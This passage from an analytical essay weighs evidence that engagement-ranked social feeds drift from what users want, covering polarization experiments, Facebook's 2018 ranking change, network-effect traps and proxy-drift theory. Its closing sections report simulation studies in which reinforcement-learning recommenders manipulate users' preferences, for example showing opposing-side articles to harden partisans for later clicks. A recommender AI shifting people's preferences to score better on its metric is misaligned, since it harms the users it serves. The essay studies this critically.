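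X also made choices that had little to do with engagement. Its 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts by paying subscribers. If those subscribers leaned right, this would have favoured conservative posts over others that readers found equally engaging. Gauthier and colleagues note that their results depend partly on the owner's preferences. Separating these causes would require removing the subscriber boost and similar rules from some users' feeds while keeping the weights on likes and replies, a test that X could run easily but outsiders would find very hard.

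A shift to the right is no more harmful in itself than a shift to the left, and some users may value what they learned. But people in either party could reasonably object if a formula designed to raise engagement also changes how their fellow citizens see a war or a criminal case.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

A more direct test of whether feeds cause hostility is to change how much hostile material people see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X in the summer of 2024 and described the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. The researchers had 1,256 Democrats and Republicans install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. *Science* published the study the following year.

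A language model scored every political post for eight attitudes, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About one post in ten met this threshold before the researchers changed the feeds. After three days with normal feeds, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts far down some participants' feeds in one experiment and adding more of them in the other. Control groups in both experiments kept their normal feeds.

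| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | 91% lower | 23% higher |
| Warmth toward the other party after the study | 2.1 degrees warmer | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100 scale) | 5.1 points lower | 5.1 points higher |

Piccardi and colleagues write that the changes in warmth were comparable in size to about three years of the long-term US trend. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that a two-degree shift might look small but was meaningful in this field. The three-year comparison could mislead, though, because the researchers measured the effect the day after the study and don't know how long it lasted. The estimates were also imprecise. The true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

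This study shows that hostile posts make people colder toward the other party, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking is responsible for those posts. The Twitter audit's figures imply that switching to a chronological feed would remove about a sixth of the hostile political tweets. If warmth changes in proportion to exposure, that would warm feelings toward the other party by about 0.4 degrees, which is less than 0.02 SD and too little for the Facebook or X experiments to detect reliably. The estimate is rough because the two studies defined hostility differently, but it suggests that the null results and the positive one are compatible.

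In this study, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An engagement ranking might therefore spread hostility mainly by promoting political posts in general.

Reordering the feeds had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked or reshared posts. Piccardi and colleagues infer that any effect would be small, but their data are also consistent with a larger one. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, about twice the control group's 0.52%, and the study was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance. The much larger Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives better support for the idea that a platform can reduce polarization without losing engagement.

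### The YouTube rabbit hole

The best-known story about feeds and extremism comes from a 2018 *New York Times* column by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. She wrote that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube recommended white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She noticed a similar pattern with harmless subjects, such as jogging videos that led to videos about ultramarathons. She suspected that people watch longer when each video is a little more extreme than the last, so software trained to increase watch time would learn to lead them down a "rabbit hole".

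The early evidence was mixed. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 72 million comments on political YouTube channels and found that many people who had commented on milder right-wing channels later commented on white nationalist ones. This shows that some viewers moved toward more extreme channels, but not that YouTube's software caused the move. When the researchers collected YouTube's recommendations, they could reach the most extreme channels through recommended channels but not through recommended videos.

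Later studies weakened the claim further. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already held resentful attitudes about race and gender. These viewers usually subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended these channels' videos to anyone else.

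Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to test how much YouTube's recommendations contribute to partisan viewing. Each account first watched the same videos as a real person. Some then kept copying that person, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material, especially when they had first copied a heavy viewer of partisan videos. On average, then, the real viewers chose more partisan videos than the recommendations would have led them to.

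To test whether recommendations change opinions, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a site resembling YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations influenced what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. Gauthier and colleagues likewise summarize the research on YouTube as finding little evidence of filter bubbles.

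Tufekci may still have been right about 2016, because the strongest evidence comes from after January 2019, when YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content. Studies of average users could also miss a recommender that radicalizes one person in 100,000, which would matter on a site with so many viewers. But the evidence doesn't establish the rabbit hole as a harm of engagement ranking.

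### Changing everyone's feed at once

Like the platforms' own A/B tests, experiments on individuals can't detect harm that reaches both the treatment and control groups, however large the sample. A Facebook user with a chronological feed in 2020 still read posts by friends who were using the ranked feed, and by politicians and journalists who had learned which posts the ranking promoted.

Creators do adapt, as YouTube's "reply girls" did, but they are unlikely to change their style because a few thousand people in an experiment have different feeds. Three months may also be too short for hostile posts to change attitudes that people have held for decades.

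The blogger tecunningham tries to allow for these differences and guesses that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments measured. If the experiments could have missed an effect of at most 0.03 SD, the total would be at most 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or between a quarter and a bit over half of the rise in American polarization since 1978. The same post also gives reasons to think social media played a smaller part. American polarization had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online, and many other countries with the same platforms saw no similar rise.

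Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model what happens when a platform changes the ranking for everyone. In their model, people choose which news items to open and which to "highlight" by liking or sharing them. The platform ranks each item by its popularity:

popularity = clicks + η × highlights

The number η is the weight the platform puts on highlights. The model assumes that people tend to open items they agree with and items near the top of the feed. It also assumes that people highlight only items close to their own views, and that people with extreme views highlight more often.

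Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderate article gets 100 clicks and 5 highlights, while an extreme one gets 60 clicks and 20 highlights. If η, the weight on each highlight, is 1, the moderate article leads by 105 to 80. If η is 5, the extreme article leads by 160 to 125. Once it ranks higher, more people open it, which makes it even more popular. Raising η therefore increases engagement, but it also shifts people's reading toward the two extremes and makes what they read less accurate on average.

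The weight that maximizes engagement is generally higher than the weight that would be best for society. Germano and colleagues suggest a tax on each highlight, similar to a pollution tax. This would give the platform a reason to lower the weight without anyone having to decide which posts are false or extreme. In the model, personalizing the ranking raises engagement and polarization but has little effect on accuracy.

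The researchers tested the model using Facebook's 2018 move to "meaningful social interactions", which gave more weight to shares and reactions. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, they compared people who got their political information online, particularly from Facebook, with people who didn't, before and after the change. The online group became more likely to report extreme political positions and showed more affective polarization than the other group. Some of the difference may have taken time to appear, which would help explain why a three-month experiment found no effect.

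This is some of the best evidence that a change in engagement ranking polarized a population, but it is weaker than a randomized experiment. People who get their politics online differ from those who don't, and they may have reacted differently to the elections and other events of the time. In the model, extreme items rank higher because their readers are especially eager to like and share them. That assumption is questionable, because hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones in Piccardi and colleagues' data. The two findings could both be right, since extreme posts aren't necessarily hostile.

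## Whether market success keeps the proxy in place

A firm can rank by a bad measure for a while because nobody there has noticed the problem. YouTube ranked by clicks until its staff saw what that was doing to viewers, then changed its target within about a year, which an optimist can call ordinary trial and error. But the fourth premise of the argument from feeds is that commercial success keeps a proxy in place even after people know what is wrong with it.

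A proxy is entrenched when the firm knows it diverges from what users want and has a workable alternative, but keeps the proxy because it would lose money or market position by replacing it. The market is to blame only when all of these conditions hold. A firm that doesn't know about the divergence needs better research. If there is no workable alternative, someone has to invent one, which is roughly how Vendrov and Nixon explained the lack of better feeds.

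### Users who stay but wish the app were gone

Social networks are harder to leave than most products, because anyone who leaves alone loses touch with the people who stay. This weakens the optimist's expectation that unhappy customers will discipline a firm by leaving. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measures the difficulty in money, using a survey of American college students from the summer of 2023. Its main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

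The researchers first asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate the app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. A computer would then draw an offer for a randomly selected student, who would deactivate the app for that amount if they had asked for less. Students therefore had no reason to exaggerate their price.

The researchers then described a mass deactivation, which they said they would run at a university if they recruited two-thirds of its students. Students said how much money they would want to leave if all the other participants had been offered money to leave too. Finally, they said how much they valued deactivating every participant's account, including their own.

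| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when the other participants have been asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The change of sign in the last row is what Bursztyn and colleagues call a trap. If a world without the app counts as zero, then:

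price of leaving alone = value of using the app − value of going without it while others use it

Compared with a world without TikTok, students are on average $24 worse off using it and $79 worse off going without it while everyone else has it. Using it is therefore $55 better than being the only one without it, so a student who keeps the app is choosing sensibly. But a researcher who asks only about quitting alone will conclude that TikTok makes the student $55 better off, rather than $24 worse off. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out.

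Users disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users would have paid to have everyone leave, but only 46% of Instagram users would. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users invited to the deactivation study were willing to join, and those who refused probably like the apps more. Even so, 39% of the people who refused the Instagram study said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The researchers also asked the same questions about map apps, which don't make non-users feel excluded, and people wanted to be paid before they would agree to everyone losing access. The unusual questions are therefore less likely to explain the results for TikTok and Instagram.

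A larger study, *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, gives a more favourable picture. Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19,923 American users and found that they valued a month of access at amounts ranging from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. Direct connections to other people accounted for only 8.1% to 23.7% of that value, which suggests that most of it comes from something other than users' particular friends. But Aral and colleagues asked people to price leaving while everyone else stayed, so the totals would be just as high if many users were trapped, staying only because others did.

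A similar problem can affect what people post. The theoretical paper *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) models users who post a more popular opinion than the one they hold. Each user gains some popularity, but when everyone who shares their real view does the same, that view disappears from the platform and they all read more of what they disagree with.

These traps show that people can use a product heavily while wishing it didn't exist, but not that ranking by engagement is the reason. Students in 2005 might have felt trapped by Facebook even though it had no feed then. When network effects make it hard for users to leave, a platform can keep a poor ranking. It could also try a better one at little risk of losing users, but it is under no pressure to do so.

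Market success may add a worse incentive. In a 2026 policy summary, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Their earlier paper gives the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so everyone can see who lacks an iPhone.

### How competition can make feeds worse

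If one company won't improve its feed, a rival might offer a better one. Competition can solve the problem this way if people leave one app for the other. Most people keep several apps, though, and spend the most time on the most engaging one.

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models platforms that are free to use and earn money in proportion to the time a user spends on them. Each platform chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive platform is less worth joining, but each extra minute on it is more tempting. The user sees how addictive each platform is, decides which to join, and then divides her time among those she joins.

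The paper suggests several formulas for the benefit a user gets. One of them, in its simplest form, is:

benefit from an app = 1 − e^−(hours spent − addictiveness)

Suppose the user has one hour a day to spend. The formula then gives these results:

| Market | Addictiveness of each app | User's total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One app | 0 | 0.63 |
| Two apps, if neither becomes addictive | 0 | 0.79 |
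| Two apps competing for her time | 0.17 | 0.56 |

A lone app gets the user's whole hour anyway, so it gains nothing by becoming addictive. With two apps, she enjoys the variety, but each can take time from the other by becoming more addictive. If one raises its addictiveness to 0.1, its share of the hour grows from 30 minutes to 33, and the other has to respond. They stop at about 0.17, because beyond that she would drop one of them. She ends up worse off than with a single app, and each company still gets only 30 minutes. If making an app addictive costs money, both companies would earn more by agreeing not to do it, but either would earn less if it stopped alone.

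The result reverses when the user has plenty of time. A lone app can then keep her longer by becoming more addictive, and it will do so until she barely gains from joining. If there is a rival, she can switch to it, so both apps have to be less addictive.

Which case is more realistic depends on whether apps mostly take time from each other. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, people who left Facebook or Instagram spent most or all of the time they saved on other apps. That looks more like the first case, though nobody has tested the model directly. The model also assumes that users foresee how addictive an app will be, which seems unlikely for a child opening a first account.

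Ichihashi and Kim find that platforms paid a flat fee would choose no addictiveness, since extra minutes bring them no money. This supports the Netflix engineer's point about subscriptions. Free platforms can still sometimes leave users better off, because someone who refuses one addictive app can get a lot out of the others, so each app has to offer more to win her over.

A company in the first case could know that its feed is too hard to stop using and have a gentler version ready, but lose users' time to rivals if it launched that version. That meets all three conditions for entrenchment, even if everyone at the company means well.

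### Facebook's change of 2018

Facebook is the best case for studying entrenchment in practice, because leaked documents show what its staff knew. On 11 January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Users would see more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands, and would probably spend less time on Facebook.

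Three weeks later, Facebook (2018) announced that recent changes had reduced time spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day. On Meta's earnings call, Zuckerberg put the reduction at about 5%, or around two minutes a day for each daily user. Computerworld noted that the drop came before the News Feed change, and Zuckerberg attributed it to showing fewer viral videos, although people sometimes attribute it to the new ranking goal. Whatever the cause, Facebook was willing to give up some engagement and to present the cut to investors as an achievement.

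The new goal was still a weighted sum of interactions. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that a like earned one point and a substantial comment earned 30. They also found a second motive in the company's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The change was meant to reverse the decline, so it replaced passive forms of engagement with active ones.

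Publishers noticed which posts now did well. In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was going viral and that this encouraged publishers to make more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed list of remarks that nearly every white person had supposedly made, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals did poorly. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook's own researchers found that political parties were also turning towards outrage, and warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

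Users who had the new ranking didn't report being worse off. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on leaked documents and a workshop with people from seven large platforms, describes a test in which Facebook withheld the 2018 change from some users. Among those who got it, the number reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing after six months. But both groups were reading the work of publishers who had already adapted to the new formula. The staff's warnings and the survey can both be right if the change pleased users slightly and made public debate worse.

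Facebook adopted some of the proposed fixes. In the spring of 2020, it stopped boosting posts about politics and health that its software predicted long chains of people would reshare. By 2021 it had stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. The Washington Post reported that Facebook also cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero in September 2020, after which people saw less misinformation and used the site as much as before.

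Other fixes stalled. Hagey and Horwitz report that when staff proposed ending the boost for reshares on all subjects, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. This is the clearest evidence for entrenchment in the record, because staff had identified the problem and had a remedy that had worked for politics and health, but Zuckerberg made its wider use conditional on the metric they blamed.

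Facebook also had non-financial reasons to resist changing its feed. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) described an earlier proposal to reduce the influence of extremely active users. Executives objected that it was paternalistic and would affect conservative pages more than liberal ones, and the company launched a much weaker version. Eli Pariser, who had talked to Facebook officials about polarization, told the newspaper that the company did some sincere soul-searching after 2016 but then came to feel that the media would hate it whatever it did. A subscription-funded Facebook might have faced the same political pressure.

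The leaked documents also overrepresent conflict, since employees have more reason to leak a refusal than a routine approval. The documents support the view that engagement was partly entrenched, with Facebook giving it up where the harm was most visible but defending it elsewhere.

### Fixes that paid for themselves

An optimist would expect a company to keep fixing its feed if better ranking brought people back. Cunningham and colleagues found some cases where better ranking did bring people back. They distinguish engagement with individual posts from retention, which measures whether people keep using the platform. They also discuss quality scores, which rate a post the same way for every viewer, for instance by estimating how likely it is to be clickbait.

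| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality scores from ranking for a random group | Posts viewed rose about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube pushed down videos it classed as "trashy" | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and grown after three months |

Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Based on tests that short, Facebook would have dropped its quality scores and YouTube would have kept promoting trashy videos. Both mistakes would have come from testing too briefly, and a company that ran longer tests could fix them and make more money.

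Google found something similar with advertisements. In a 2015 paper, *Focusing on the Long-term*, Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang asked what happens when a search engine shows more of them. Revenue rises at first, but people who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore all advertisements. To measure this, the researchers showed two groups different advertisements for a period, then showed both groups the same ones and compared how often they clicked. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from habits formed earlier. Google used the findings to justify halving the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages.

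This case supports the optimist, but it was an easy one. Google could measure the harm because it showed up in the clicks that earn Google money. People who search with a question also know fairly soon whether they got an answer.

Satisfaction surveys come closer to replacing the proxy. YouTube asks some viewers what they thought of a video, trains a model to predict how other viewers would answer, and uses the predictions in ranking. Viewers tend to give everything four or five stars, so one version of the survey offered answers that ran from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used surveys about individual posts.

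Platforms' predictions of users' survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explains about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend on how the question is worded, since people may like a post without thinking it is good for the world. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was linked to long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using surveys in ranking helps retention. For now, platforms use these predictions alongside engagement rather than in place of it.

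Critics most often mention a chronological feed as the alternative, but a company that switched to one would lose a great deal of use. In the 2020 election experiment, a chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter kept on a mostly chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The switch might not benefit users much, since people in the Twitter audit liked the chronological and ranked selections about equally.

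Cunningham and colleagues think platforms have neglected ways of ranking that would help both users and the business. Several of these researchers worked at platforms, and much of their evidence comes from companies that chose what to disclose. If they are right, what looks like entrenchment is partly ignorance of better ways to rank. Even the weights that would maximize retention are hard to find, because a company can't run enough long experiments to compare every combination.

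### Whether retention is a better target

Retention is a better guide to users' interests than clicks because it reflects what people do after they have had time to change their minds. Someone fooled by a thumbnail clicks once, but may stop opening an app that fools them every day. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the deliberate self decides whether to open the app, while scrolling on is often impulsive, so a metric based on opening the app should track users' interests more closely than one based on scrolling.

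However, it sets a low bar. A user with no other choice would open the moreish feed B from the earlier example every day, even if each visit left them barely better off. A team that counted daily visits would score B the same as feed A, which was worth far more to the user, and would find out that B was failing only when a better rival arrived or B's value dropped below zero.

People also return to feeds for reasons that have little to do with being glad they used them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that using apps today makes people want to use them more later, so a feed can raise retention by forming a habit. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study would have counted as loyal TikTok users even though they wished everyone would leave it. And a user who enjoys insulting the other political party may be happy to come back for years, to the detriment of other people.

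A longer measurement period corrects errors that users eventually notice and act on, such as clickbait and bad advertisements, but not traps, habits or harm to other people. To address those, a company would have to be willing to launch changes that users endorse on reflection even though they lower retention. There are few public examples. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes on posts reduced unfavourable comparison with others by 2%, without affecting general wellbeing. Meta made hiding them optional. According to an internal document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The benefit was small enough that the company's decision is hard to condemn, but the figures show that a default can strongly affect what users see even when they are free to change it.

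### Juries and legislatures

Some pressure has come from outside the market. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal on 15 July.

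The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence contributed to KGM's troubles, so its verdict can't settle the scientific dispute over how the apps affect the average teenager. Meta says that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app. The small average effects in the experiments on adults give that some support, though they are compatible with serious harm to a few people.

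The case also depended on a distinction between design and content that critics can fairly question. Section 230, a US law of 1996, shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so KGM's lawyers concentrated on design features such as endless scrolling and videos that play automatically. But these features would not hook users if the posts were dull. If content is part of what hooks users, the companies can reasonably argue that the lawsuit in effect holds them responsible for content, and they made similar objections throughout the trial.

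For companies of this size, $6 million is trivial. Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, or $6 million roughly every 16 minutes. The threat is the thousands of similar lawsuits that the verdict could influence. If 3,000 other plaintiffs won as much, the total would be $18 billion. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury set a $375 million penalty against Meta for harm to children's mental health and safety. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

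Because the lawsuits focus on design, the ranking objective might stay the same even if KGM wins on appeal. Meta could make scrolling stop after 20 posts and still choose those 20 by predicted engagement. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the lawsuits target moreishness more than the choice of items.

Legislators have targeted the ranking more directly. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict feeds based on a minor's personal data unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand. These laws push young users towards feeds of accounts they follow, but Twitter users with mostly chronological feeds saw about 8% more borderline abusive posts, perhaps because the ordinary ranking had been filtering some of them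 out.

The European Union requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive enough to break the Digital Services Act, citing endless scrolling, automatic play, notifications and the personalized recommender. TikTok disputed the finding, which the Commission could still revise. Unlike the Los Angeles plaintiff, the Commission can demand changes to the recommender and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

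In Russell's example, a single household robot that cooked a cat would end the industry without a court ruling, because every customer would understand what had happened. Instagram had been on the market for 15 years before the Los Angeles jury reached its verdict, and people kept using it and advertisers kept paying throughout. If the jury was right, Instagram's commercial success in those years was poor evidence that it was safe for children.

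An optimist can answer that markets have always worked alongside courts. A company that makes defective wiper blades also faces lawsuits, and once harming users becomes expensive, the market will favour products that harm them less. This reply is fair, and it fits Aschenbrenner's version of the argument, which never relied on customers alone. But it means that a product's early success shows little about harms that take years to reach court.

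Courts also need a plaintiff. KGM could describe what happened to her and ask a jury to connect it to two companies. Someone whose neighbours have grown more contemptuous because of what they read on Facebook has nobody obvious to sue and no way to prove which posts caused the change.

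## How far an engagement proxy can drift from what users want

An optimist can accept most of the case against feeds and still be optimistic about the goals markets select in AI if engagement was a near miss, meaning a goal close enough to the intended one that pursuing it still serves people tolerably well. Whether engagement was that close depends on how much users lose when a company optimizes hard for it, and on whether anything stops the loss from growing.

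### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about how far a proxy can drift from what a person wants. In its model, a person values several things and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point a system can provide more of one thing only by providing less of another. The person gives the system a proxy that omits at least one thing they value, and the system keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can.

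Whatever the proxy omits adds nothing to the system's score, so the system takes resources away from those things whenever it can use the resources elsewhere. If the system ever reaches a stable state, everything the proxy omits will be at its minimum.

Suppose a feed divides 10 units of a user's time between posts that hold attention, *h*, and posts that leave the user calm, *c*:

true value = √*h* + √*c*

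proxy = √*h*

With square roots, each extra unit of either kind adds less than the one before. In the last column of the table, natural logarithms replace the square roots in the true value.

| Split (*h* / *c*) | Proxy | True value with roots | True value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 / 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9 / 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 / 0.1 | 3.15 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
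| 10 / 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | falls without limit |

Optimizing the proxy helps the user at first, as the feed moves from 1/9 to 5/5. Between 5/5 and 10/0, the proxy keeps rising, from 2.24 to 3.16, but the true value falls from 4.47 to 3.16, a loss of 29%. With square roots, the loss stops there, because the number of calm posts can't fall below zero and the user still gets some value from the rest. With logarithms, the true value falls without limit as the number of calm posts approaches zero.

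Under the theorem, the true value eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold, whichever incomplete proxy the designer chose and however the system optimizes it. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or terrible. This holds, for example, if the values of different things add up and the value of each extra unit of any one, relative to the resources it takes, shrinks toward zero. The second is that at least one thing the proxy omits can fall low enough to cause such a loss. The example with roots fails the second condition.

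Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a feed whose designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. If all four start at 5, the total value is 20. Optimizing a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement quality would raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. That is also a loss of 29%, and the loss doesn't grow beyond that. A feed can therefore fit the general pattern of the theorem without unlimited loss.

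### Users who quit and companies that change the proxy

The model doesn't let users leave. Suppose they could, and that in the version with roots an evening without the app is worth 4.0 to them. They would quit once the feed went past 9/1, so a company that wanted to keep them would have to stop there. Being able to leave also limits the user's loss in the version with logarithms.

The minimum benefit a feed must give users to keep them can be low, since users of the moreish feed B kept opening it for almost no gain. That minimum can also fall, as it did for students who would have been unhappy without TikTok only because everyone else had it. And it protects only the feed's users, not anyone else the feed harms.

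The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes, but companies revise theirs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend such revisions, and they also recommend preventing the system from affecting anything the proxy omits. If a feed has to leave 5 units for calm posts, it can raise the proxy only by using resources that would otherwise go to waste, so any gain is a real gain for the user. But the company would have to protect everything users care about, including things it left out of the proxy because it couldn't measure them.

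Under the first remedy, people regularly check the results and either change the proxy or switch the system off. At a 9/1 split, a little more calm is worth about three times as much as a little more attention-holding content, so the company could make calm the proxy until the split was even, and then stop. Improvement is guaranteed only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react. If it might destroy a great deal of calm for a tiny gain in attention, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies would eventually reach the best possible outcome, but acknowledge that each is hard to put into practice.

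YouTube revised its proxy in this way when it moved from clicks to watch time. In the model, however, whoever revises the proxy can see how users are doing and wants them to do well. A company that judges each new proxy by its effect on daily use is checking one proxy against another, and both may omit the same things.

### Changing users to make them predictable

In these examples, the feed drifts from what users want, but their preferences don't change. Stuart Russell made the more alarming claim in *Human Compatible* that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks does best by changing users' preferences to make them more predictable. He thought people with more extreme political views were easier to predict, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

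In this invented example, a feed gets more clicks by hardening a user's views. A moderate user clicks on 30% of the posts that suit her best. If the feed instead showed her 20 provocative posts, she would click on only 10% of them, but they would harden her views so much that she would click on 60% of the posts that followed. Over 100 posts, the feed would get 50 clicks by provoking her first, compared with 30 if it showed her only posts that suited her original views, and it would be ahead from the 34th post on.

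Training a system to get only the next click wouldn't favour this strategy, since each provocative post does worse than the alternative. Reinforcement learning could favour it, because the system learns by trial and error to maximize total reward over a long sequence. Russell's description therefore doesn't fit a simple click predictor very well. But *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) names YouTube and Meta among the companies that have worked on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning.

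A short-sighted system may still be unsafe if a longer-sighted process selects it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if the system behaves as though it weren't there. To see what might reveal one, they trained 20 simulated news recommenders and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with altered copies of the most accurate. Users' interests drifted faster and further than they did without this selection, and the mix of users changed faster as some types stopped using the service.

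A/B testing resembles this procedure, since a company also keeps the versions that score best over some period. It might therefore favour a feed that changes its users, even if nobody trained the feed to plan ahead. This is only an analogy. Krueger and colleagues also built the drift into their simulation by assuming that seeing an article always increases interest in its topic, so they tested only whether selection would exploit the drift.

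*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) distinguishes between a system that could learn to manipulate users and one that does. It defines a system as exploiting "user tampering" if the system makes a recommendation it wouldn't have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences.

Researchers trained a system to recommend 30 political articles in a row to simulated users, drawing on left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A typical "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The system learned to use the first few recommendations to work out which side the user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles. They rarely clicked on these, but the articles pushed them further left, so that they would click more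 reliably on left-wing articles later. The system tampered with four of the five simulated users, all except the centrist.

The strategy works because Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that people become more partisan when they see articles from the other side. They based this on earlier studies of social media, but said their version was greatly simplified. The 2020 experiment that cut like-minded content on Facebook by about a third found no change in polarization, so the effect may be weaker or absent on real feeds.

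### What a long-term system did in simulation

Carroll and colleagues compared a system that maximized immediate engagement with one that maximized it over ten steps. They scored the items that simulated users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their original ones, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. The third set roughly approximates how people's tastes would have changed without a recommender.

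| System | Score by current preferences | By original preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, partly by moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Users would have been slightly better off with nothing, judging by their original tastes. An engagement metric doesn't show this, because it measures how well a feed satisfies users' current preferences, regardless of how those preferences formed.

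The penalty largely fixed the problem, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company that measured success by engagement would see as a failure. The penalty is also crude, because someone whose feed led them to take up chess would score badly by their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a recommender that tries to keep people's tastes fixed.

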